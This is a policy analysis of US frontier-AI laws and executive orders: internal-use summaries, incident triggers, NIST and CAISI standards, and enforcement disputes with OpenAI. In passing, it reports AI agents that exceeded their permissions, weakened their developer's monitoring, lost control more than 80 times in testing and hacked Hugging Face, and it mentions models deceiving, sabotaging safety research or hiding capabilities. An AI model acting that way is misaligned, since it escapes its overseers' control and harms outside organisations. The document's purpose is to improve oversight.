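A developer's staff usually use its most capable models before customers do, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Summaries of internal use are meant to inform the authorities of the resulting risk, even when there has been no incident. Large developers send these summaries every three months by default, but the regimes differ on who can change the schedule.

| Regime | What the developer sends | Can it choose a different schedule? |
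| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Summary of "any assessment" | Yes, if reasonable and notified in writing |
| New York | Summary of "any assessment" | Only if the office agrees |
| Illinois | Summary of "any assessment" | Apparently only if the agency agrees |
| FRONTIER Act | Summary of "an assessment" | Only if the Under Secretary agrees |

In California, a developer could report once a year and argue that this schedule was reasonable. A model that staff began using in January might then not appear in a summary until December, by which time the company could have released or replaced it.

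The state laws require a summary of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that hasn't done one has nothing to summarise. The federal wording, "an" assessment, can more easily be read as requiring one every period. California also requires developers to describe in their plans how they assess internal risk, which should give them something to summarise, but OpenAI's plan commits only "in some cases" to assessing the internal risk from models that circumvent oversight.

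Arnold and Llerena point out that if only an assessment triggers a report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to assess less so that they have less to report. None of the state laws sets such a minimum for these summaries or specifies which facts they must contain. One sentence saying that the company assessed internal use and found the risk acceptable might be enough.

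A useful summary would identify each important internal model and explain how much more capable it is than publicly available models. It would describe what the model is allowed to do, such as changing the company's code or running without supervision, and which safeguards are off. It would also list each time the model exceeded its permissions, how long staff took to notice, and what they changed afterwards. Most of this takes little extra work for a company that already tracks its agents.

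If OpenAI had sent California a summary like that at the end of June, the summary could have included the irregular activity from May. Officials would then have had at least some sign of trouble before Hugging Face found an intruder. Under the current wording, OpenAI could leave that activity out unless it appeared in a risk assessment. OpenAI might also argue that testing a model isn't "internal use", a term the statute doesn't define.

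Internal-use summaries also may not reach the people who could act on them. New York's office can share them with other government bodies, but the sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security, which the federal government is better placed to handle than a state emergency agency.

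### Should the triggers be broad or narrow?

The main argument for broad triggers is that an authority should learn about a danger before it kills someone. If an AI causes 50 deaths, the governor will hear about it even without a reporting requirement. Near misses are much easier to hide, and only the developer may know about them. KQED points out that companies that haven't disclosed any escapes may still have had some. Voluntary disclosure also brings more scrutiny to the more open companies, which gives the others a reason to stay quiet.

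Broad triggers can produce so many minor reports that a small state office could easily miss an important one. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 an agent does something it had no permission to do. That is 10 events a day, or 3,650 a year. If each required its own report within 72 hours, the company would always have about 30 in preparation. Most would concern something like an agent opening the wrong folder.

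Some of the FRONTIER Act's reporting triggers could be too broad. It would require developers to report any "unauthorized access" to model weights, which could include an engineer opening a file the day after their permission expired. "Loss of control" could be similarly broad if the Under Secretary doesn't clarify it. Broad triggers might also discourage developers from monitoring their agents closely, since closer monitoring would find more incidents to report.

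A broad trigger can still allow short reports and later deadlines. Arnold and Llerena suggest making reporting categories narrower as the required disclosures become more burdensome. If a quick report would interfere with the response to an incident, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

How soon a developer must report an event should probably depend on whether it affects outsiders. If a model attacks another organisation, or someone steals the weights, the developer should notify the authority within 72 hours and warn the victim at least as fast, so that other people can protect themselves. Near misses inside the company can usually wait for the next internal-use summary, which could give the number of each kind and describe the worst few. That summary would cover the agents that weakened OpenAI's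 monitoring, and nobody would first have to decide whether they meant to deceive.

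## What is left open when the standards are delegated to NIST?

Legislators who want developers to test their models rarely know how the tests should work, so they leave the details to a technical body. In the United States this is often the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST writes guidance but has no general power to make companies follow it. Leaving the details to NIST can also cause problems of timing. For example, the executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required developers to report test results before NIST had written the guidance for the tests.

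### The executive order of 2023

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected both, and how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST".

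Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write that guidance, meant to enable developers to run red-team tests. The section did not require NIST to decide what test result would make a model too dangerous to release.

Commerce therefore had to act by 28 January 2024 and NIST by 26 July 2024, a date the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Timeline* also gives. Even if both met their deadlines, developers would have to report red-team results for almost six months before the guidance existed.

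The drafters had seen this coming and included an interim clause. Until NIST finished, a company had to report the results of any red-team testing it had conducted on four subjects:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to "influence real or virtual events"
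- the possibility that a model could replicate itself or spread

The company also had to describe its related safety measures. The clause had no expiry date, so a delay at NIST would not have ended the duty. But the duty covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run. A developer that had never tested its model for biological risks had nothing to report on them, and two developers that had tested for them could send scores from different tests.

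The order had a similar stopgap for deciding which models it covered. Until Commerce defined the technical conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order is no longer in force, but the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act still use the 10^26 threshold it introduced.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president ensure American industry can supply the country's defence. The act lets the government collect information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can produce.

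Commerce therefore had to explain why AI safety was a question of defence supply. It argued in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that makers of military equipment would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them. This is a reasonable argument for collecting test results, but it would be a much weaker basis for requiring a model to pass a test, which the proposed rule did not require.

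Commerce first sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. The proposed rule followed in September and would have required regular reports.

| What the company had to do | When |
| --- | --- |
| Notify Commerce of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any very large computing cluster, including those planned for the next six months | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
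| Answer Commerce's questions | Within 30 days |
| Complete an incomplete answer | Within 14 days |
| Answer follow-up questions | Within 7 days |
| Confirm that it had nothing new to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters |

A developer that planned in April 2025 to start a large training run in September would have had to notify Commerce by 15 April. If Commerce had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May, about three months before training began. None of the three state laws gives a government such early notice.

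The questions had to cover the order's three subjects, plus any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The item on red-team tests no longer mentioned NIST. It covered results in "relevant AI red-team testing", so the duty would not have depended on when, or whether, NIST finished its guidance.

Commerce's power to ask questions would have partly made up for the missing standard. If a company reported that its model had failed a hacking test, Commerce could have asked how many attempts the testers made and whether the safeguards were on, and the company would have had a week to answer. This would have worked only if officials knew what to ask, but it is more than California can do with a published summary.

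The burden looks modest. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, criticized the thresholds.

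The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. A later order, reproduced by Counsel Stack, directed agencies to find any actions taken under the revoked order that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

### What NIST had finished by then

NIST published a good deal by its July 2024 deadline, including final guides to managing the risks of generative AI and to developing AI software securely. The closest thing to the red-team guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, came out only as a draft for public comment. NIST published a second draft in January 2025, a few days before the revocation.

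The guidance that section 4.2 relied on was never final while the order was in force. The order lasted less than 15 months, and the interim clause, written to cover the first six months, applied for nearly all of the reporting period.

The draft advised developers to work out how people could misuse a model, measure the risk and manage it before release, but it let them decide how much risk to accept. A final version might therefore not have changed much.

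### Guidance without a pass mark

The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's best-known AI document, has the same limitation. Published in January 2023, it organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends practices such as clear responsibilities, regular testing and written records, but by design it doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

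Two developers could carefully follow NIST's framework, run the same biology test, and still reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. One might decide to withhold its model if novices with access to it score at least 5 percentage points higher than novices without it, while the other sets its limit at 40 points. If the novices with access score 20 points higher in both cases, the first developer withholds its model and the second releases its own, and both can truthfully report that they followed the framework.

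More recent work has produced actual tests. NIST evaluates frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it again in the autumn of 2026, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", but CAISI is still the more familiar name. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that it developed with CAISI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, whose answers could be used for good or harm.

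Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered anyway.

A shared benchmark like this lets a regulator compare developers, which the reports under the 2023 order didn't reliably allow. But it's unclear what a regulator should conclude from a score of 67%. A high score could mean that a model would help someone make a weapon, or just that it is good at chemistry. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. CAISI has not published a score above which a model would be too dangerous to release.

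NIST also announced a broader AI evaluation platform in July 2026. It will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). These grades will be more useful than results from tests that developers choose themselves, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failing grade.

### When voluntary guidance becomes binding

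California's SB 53 requires a plan to describe how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name NIST or any particular standard, and it doesn't require the developer to meet one.

But a large developer must also comply with its own plan, so it can turn voluntary guidance into a legal duty by promising to follow it. The strength of that duty depends on the wording. OpenAI describes its plan only as "informed by" NIST's framework, wording that commits the company to nothing. If it had written "we follow the framework", a prosecutor could accuse it of breaking that promise, but a court would struggle to decide the case because NIST wrote the framework for organisations to adapt, not as a list of requirements. A promise to keep one specific record that the framework recommends would be easy to enforce.

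A prosecutor might unfairly treat a suggestion in NIST's framework as a rule, even if the developer never meant to accept it as one. A developer might also unfairly cite NIST as if the agency had approved its plan, although NIST doesn't certify that anyone follows the framework.

SB 53 handles the problem better in its rules on incident reports, because everyone would know in advance which document was binding and on whom. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, but if it makes that choice and doesn't comply, it violates state law.

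The wording of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is looser than California's. It would require developers to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches, best practices, frameworks and methods, and it does not use the word "standards". A voluntary NIST document would probably count, but so might a weak practice that most of the industry shared.

### Standards that age

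NIST published its framework two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, and long before companies let AI agents work on their own for hours. Much of its advice, such as keeping records and assigning responsibility, is general enough to still apply, but the framework does not help developers decide how to test an agent that may try to leave its test environment.

SB 53 doesn't specify what happens if a developer promises to follow a NIST document and NIST then revises it. A promise to follow the old version lets the developer keep using methods that NIST has abandoned, while a promise to follow the current version lets NIST change the developer's legal duties without any decision by California. A developer can avoid the problem by naming the version in its plan and updating the plan when a new version comes out.

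Technical thresholds can become outdated within months. The 2023 order covered computing clusters whose machines were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and less than a year later Commerce proposed raising the threshold to 300.

Tests also become less useful once their questions leak into training data, so Scale has kept DualChem's data private. This should keep the benchmark useful for longer, but developers can't run the test themselves, and outside researchers can't check the quality of the questions. A regulator could publish the scoring rules and a few sample questions while keeping the other questions private.

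The FRONTIER Act at least provides for assessment methods becoming outdated. Outside assessors of the very largest developers would have to explain how they will keep their methods up to date, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if technology made its methods obsolete.

### Does CAISI have the capacity?

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. If one specialist costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, the budget would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. They would have to cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and loss of control, for several companies that each release several models a year.

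The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

Outsiders can now see less of the centre's work. In June the Trump administration reportedly directed it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the centre's findings could be softened to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring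 it more influence and money.

This matters for the state laws even though they don't mention CAISI. Developers and state officials learn what good testing looks like partly by reading how a competent government team did it. If CAISI doesn't publish its work, a state office has to rely on the UK's AI Security Institute, on private evaluators, or on the companies it is meant to supervise.

CAISI also can't demand access to a model. It depends on agreements with developers, such as those NIST signed with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier companies. A larger budget would allow more tests, but companies could still refuse to take part.

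### The 2026 order on AI security

President Trump signed his own order on AI security, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified method for measuring models' hacking abilities and to use it to decide which models to examine more closely. Companies can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

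*Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that an earlier outline had a 90-day window and that the final order explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance.

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking part | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, hacking, influence and self-replication, in the interim list | Mainly hacking |
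| Who develops the tests | NIST, in public | Security agencies, in secret |
| What the government gets | Reports from the company | Access to the model |

The 2026 order is better in one respect, because a government that can test a model itself doesn't have to trust the company's description of its own tests. But the Congressional Research Service notes that gaps could arise if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

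The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but had still not released it to the public in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but it is much harder to see why the process should be secret too. If a developer isn't allowed to discuss a national standard, it also can't describe in its California plan how it incorporates that standard.

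Trump ended Biden's mandatory reports with one signature, and a future president could end Trump's voluntary reviews just as quickly. NIST's guidance usually survives a change of government, but a new administration can still alter it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. These topics have little to do with catastrophic risk, but any later federal changes to national standards will carry over into state laws that point to them.

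### Binding regulations or a European bridge?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would replace voluntary guidance with binding regulations on risk-management plans, after public notice and comment. The regulations could include pass marks. A new president couldn't repeal the Act by executive order, although a new Under Secretary could weaken the regulations.

The bill does much less to ensure that the office implementing it has enough money and staff. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that only one line, in the definitions, creates the Under Secretary's office. The bill authorises no funding or special hiring powers, and the fees the office could charge would cover only the cost of registering developers. Yet the office would have to write the rules, license assessors and review every incident report, with most of the regulations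 due within 180 days.

The sponsors' earlier draft would have given much of this work to CAISI. Developers would have sent their incident reports there, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have established the centre in law. The draft authorised $100 million a year for three years, ten times CAISI's current budget, and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The current bill doesn't mention CAISI.

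The LessWrong post expresses doubt that CAISI will work well in the near future, and stronger doubt that a new office would be an improvement. This seems right for the first year or two, because CAISI has testing agreements and some experienced staff, while the new office would start with neither. In the longer run, the power to make binding rules could matter more, and Congress could give the new office both that power and CAISI's staff.

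The EU instead expects European standards bodies to write harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission requests and then recognises. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. These standards take years to write, so the AI Act lets companies use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until one is published.

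The Code serves the same purpose as the interim clause in the 2023 order, but is far more thorough. The US clause listed four subjects, while the Code explains what to test, how much effort to put into testing, and what to report and when. Independent experts led the drafting. Under the AI Act, the Commission could also have imposed common rules itself if the Code had not been ready by August 2025 or if the AI Office had found it inadequate. Companies that disliked the draft therefore couldn't escape the duties by letting the talks fail.

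| | Who writes the detail? | Must developers follow it? | What if it is late? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 order | NIST | They had to report results, not pass a test | Report any tests on four subjects |
| California | No one in particular | Only what they promise in their plans | They describe whatever standards exist |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary | Yes | No interim standard |
| EU | Expert drafters, then standards bodies | They can comply by other adequate means | The Code applies until a harmonised standard exists |

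The European approach has drawbacks. The industry will strongly influence the harmonised standards because it employs many of the people who understand the subject. The eventual standard could be weaker than the Code it replaces, yet give companies that follow it a stronger legal presumption of compliance.

### The case for delegation

Despite these gaps, writing the technical details into statutes would be a mistake. Few legislators could judge whether a virology test is any good, and statutes are slower to revise than guidance. NIST produced a second draft of its misuse guidance within six months of the first, while California took a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047 to pass a narrower law without any technical requirements.

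In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, King praises the federal bill for relying on licensed assessors instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law", so that the rules can change as models and practices do.

Companies are also more likely to accept a test they helped develop, and one national test is cheaper for them than a different one in each state. NIST is good at this kind of work. Companies around the world are adopting its encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, largely because it chose the methods in an open competition that let experts attack every candidate. But the competition took almost eight years, which is far too long for AI.

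These arguments are convincing for questions of measurement, such as how many attempts a test needs or how to stop a model from recognising it, but much less so for how much risk the public should bear. Expertise in chemistry isn't enough to decide whether a better model is worth a 1% chance of a catastrophe, and NIST has sensibly avoided answering. Legislators should decide that themselves or delegate it to a regulator who answers to them. If they leave it to a body that only writes voluntary guidance, the developers will end up deciding.

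Any law that delegates the measurement should also include an interim rule. The one in the 2023 order was a single sentence asking for the results of any tests a company had conducted. A small change would have made it much stronger by requiring the company to report on each of the four subjects and to state where it had done no testing.

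## Can the duties be enforced while the standards are being written?

Most of the duties can be enforced now. California has been able to enforce SB 53 since 1 January 2026, although nobody has written a standard for how safe a frontier model must be. A court can check most of the law's duties without one.

| Duty | What a prosecutor must establish | Outside standard needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
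| File on time | The deadline and the filing date | No |
| Tell the truth | What the company stated, and that it was false | No |
| Follow its own plan | What the plan promised, and what the company did | No, if the plan is clear |
| Be safe enough | How much risk the model poses, and how much is acceptable | Yes |

The penalty clause in the California Legislature's statute lets the Attorney General sue a large developer only for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement, or breaking its own plan. The clause does not cover releasing a dangerous model.

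New York's legislature tried to impose the fourth duty. The bill it passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". When Governor Hochul signed it that December, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended act follows California's and has no such ban.

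The FRONTIER Act counts a model as adequately safe if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects $50 billion of benefits from a model that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and values each life at $10 million. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes, but if it would kill a million, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure which death toll is right, so someone with authority has to choose one.

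The bill gives that job to licensed assessors. It would penalize a very large developer for refusing to hire an assessor or withholding records from one, but apparently not for having safeguards that the assessor finds inadequate. Regulations could require some corrective action, and a separate emergency power would cover imminent risks.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of the duty to follow a plan came in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached this level but was treating it as High. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires safeguards before a High model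 is released.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as protections against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the system card clarified it. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this ability, so it considered the safeguards unnecessary.

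Critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents' wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

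To win a penalty, the Attorney General would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's binding plan. This is probably the easy part, because SB 53 had required a published plan since 1 January and OpenAI did not publish its separate legal plan until May. If the Preparedness Framework was not the plan in February, OpenAI would have to point to another document that was.

The Attorney General would then have to show that the safeguards were missing, and also that either OpenAI misread its own framework or the model did have long-range autonomy. Whether OpenAI misread its framework is a dispute about wording, and nobody can measure long-range autonomy well. OpenAI's reading adds a second condition to the promise, and OpenAI itself judges whether a model meets that condition.

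An ambiguous plan is hard to breach, so a developer has some reason to keep the wording loose and interpret it when a release is due. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify any material modification to their plans, but it doesn't specify whether an interpretation explained in a system card counts as a material modification. It should count if it removes a safeguard that a reasonable reader of the plan would have expected, because the developer would then have to defend the change publicly.

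### What has happened since February

No court has ruled on the complaint. When Fortune asked in February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale internal use.

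In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI's legal plan of May 2026 commits it to assigning each new model a risk tier in several categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, but none of the three system cards mentions the tiers. OpenAI responded that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment of loss of control.

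This complaint looks stronger than the first because anyone can check it by reading the plan and three system cards. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its plan. If it assigned them privately, SB 53 still required it to summarise the results when it released each model. OpenAI could argue that its system cards gave the same information in other words. That argument is plausible for cyberattacks, where OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", but much less plausible for loss of control.

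The state has since sued OpenAI, mainly over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and the lawsuit followed in mid-November. The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the state can treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition.

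The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These allegations concern honesty and keeping promises, so the state can pursue them without an AI standard. In August, a group of state attorneys general had already warned in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection law.

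Under the nuisance claim, a court would come closer to judging whether OpenAI was safe enough. Courts have long decided without a technical standard whether conduct was reasonable, but usually after something has gone wrong, when they know what happened and whom it affected. They would find it much harder to decide this way, before a release, whether a 1% risk was acceptable.

Even simple duties are hard to enforce if the prosecutor can't get the records. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. The court has yet to test these allegations.

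### Fair notice

Under the principle of fair notice, US law also bars the government from punishing a company for violating a rule so unclear that the company could not have known what it had to do.

A leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, had for years tolerated isolated swear words. In 2004 it announced that even one could be indecent, then found that Fox had broken the rules in two programmes broadcast before the announcement. It also fined ABC stations over a brief shot of nudity in a 2003 programme. The Supreme Court set these decisions aside because the broadcasters had no warning, but left the FCC free to change its policy for the future.

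The same reasoning would probably protect OpenAI from an SB 53 penalty for not reporting the Hugging Face intrusion. A state official testified in August that the event did not meet the reporting threshold. The Attorney General isn't necessarily bound by that view, but he would struggle to argue that OpenAI should have recognized a duty to report when the office that receives the reports did not.

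Fair notice is a weaker defence for a developer that breaks its own plan, because the developer chose the words. Courts often interpret unclear wording in a contract against whoever wrote it, but in penalty cases they tend to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. SB 53 attaches a penalty to a text that the defendant wrote, and no court has yet decided which approach should prevail. Interpreting unclear wording against the developer seems fairer here, since only the developer can remove the ambiguity and it can do so at any time.

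OpenAI published its reading when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. If the Attorney General disagrees, he could say so publicly. That would give OpenAI clear notice for its next release, even if the state never sought a penalty for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Which false statements count?

The duty to tell the truth is the easiest of the four to enforce widely, but its scope differs greatly between California and the federal bill.

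Under SB 53, no frontier developer may make a statement that is false or misleading on a material point when it describes the catastrophic risks its models pose or what it does to manage them. A large developer also must not make such a statement about whether it follows its plan. The rule can cover statements outside official documents, such as a blog post or an interview. The state doesn't have to prove that the company knew the statement was false. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law.

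The U.S. House bill has a much narrower general rule. It covers only inaccurate statements or false impressions that a developer "knowingly" conveys in a transparency report. It also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this adds little, because a company that knowingly makes a false statement is hardly acting in good faith.

| Statement | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act's general rule |
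| --- | --- | --- |
| A system card describes a biology test that staff know never took place | Covered | Covered |
| A system card gives a badly wrong score because nobody checked it | Covered, if the error is material | Not covered |
| A chief executive carelessly and wrongly assures reporters that staff watch every dangerous test | Covered | Not covered |
| A published plan describes a security team that doesn't exist | Covered | Not covered, though the company may be breaking its plan |
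| A confidential incident report knowingly leaves out most of the damage | Covered, if misleading about catastrophic risk | Not covered |

The federal bill separately prohibits false information in a large developer's registration and material misrepresentations in a very large developer's response to its assessor. Other federal law would fill some of the remaining gaps. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a crime, which would cover the false incident report in the last row. Consumer-protection law covers some public deception.

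Still, the bill leaves out the kind of statement at issue in California's lawsuit, in which the state accuses OpenAI of wrongly assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. The bill's rule would not cover such assurances if they appeared only in blog posts or interviews, even if the company knew they were false. Congress could fix this by extending the rule to all public statements about catastrophic risk, while keeping the exemption for reasonable mistakes.

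California's SB 53 prohibits false statements by every frontier developer, but its penalties apply only to large ones. A developer with $300 million in revenue could break the rule without facing a penalty under the law.

### Guidance, grace periods and safe harbours

Regulators can clarify a law before a technical standard is finished by publishing guidance on how they interpret it, which gives companies notice and lets them object. New York is better placed to do this than California because its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules "as needed". According to DWT, California's SB 53 gives the agency overseeing it no such broad power, so no one can issue a binding rule to settle what "extensively" means in the law.

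The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 90 days after it first qualifies as large to publish a plan, and any change to the size thresholds would take effect at least 180 days after the change is published. California's SB 53 has no such grace periods, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million during 2027 must have a plan on 1 January 2028, although it should be able to anticipate this. Extra time helps companies hire staff and run tests, but it doesn't help much with an unclear rule unless someone clarifies the rule in the meantime.

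In both SB 53 and the federal bill, the good-faith defence covers honest mistakes in a company's statements but not breaches of its plan. If a court found that OpenAI had breached its framework by misreading it, OpenAI's sincerity would not excuse the breach, although SB 53 does tie the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation. Extending the defence to breaches would reward companies for writing plans that are easy to misread, even if it might seem fair while the field is young.

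A safe harbour treats a company as compliant with one rule if it meets another. SB 53 has one only for incident reporting. New York has copied it and usefully added a requirement that developers following a designated federal rule also send the state copies of their federal reports.

OpenAI (2025) wanted something much broader. Its August 2025 letter asked California to consider developers compliant when they "sign onto" a parallel framework such as the EU Code, or enter into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This would have spared companies some duplicate work, but a developer can sign a code without following it, and an agreement to let CAISI test a model does not commit the developer to any level of safety. A better version would protect a developer only while it met the other framework's requirements, as SB 53's narrow safe harbour does.

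### Could a developer challenge the duty to report?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the social media company X was likely to succeed in showing that part of a California law unconstitutionally compelled speech on controversial subjects. That part required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

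Musk's AI company, xAI, sued California in December 2025 over a different law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". No developer appears to have brought a compelled-speech challenge against SB 53. The trade-secrets argument would be weaker against SB 53 because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

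Courts are more tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. A model's release date and supported languages are clearly plain facts. It is more debatable whether a company's view of its model's potential to help kill 50 people counts as one, and a challenger could cite the decision in favour of X. California could reply that it is asking about product safety, not political opinions, and that each company writes its own plan. I think the state would probably win, but its case would be weaker if it began telling companies what to conclude about their own risks.

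### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

The federal bill would create several periods in which duties and rules don't match. Suppose Congress reintroduces the July 2026 text and passes it, and the president signs it on 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March 2027 | Duties to publish transparency reports and to report incidents begin, as do the limits on state laws, because none has a later start date |
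| 28 August 2027 | Regulations are due on plans, on licensing assessors and on what counts as a substantial modification; channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries are also due |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have published a plan, registered and hired a compliance auditor |
| One year after the first suitable licence | Very large developers must have hired an assessor |

The regulations could easily be late, since the Department of Commerce never finalised its reporting rules under the 2023 executive order. If the regulations for plans took 18 months, they would arrive on 1 September 2028, six months after the plans were due.

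Until the standards are written, a developer would have to publish a plan and follow it. But without minimum requirements or an interim clause like the one in the 2023 order, the plan could address each of the bill's nine elements in one weak sentence.

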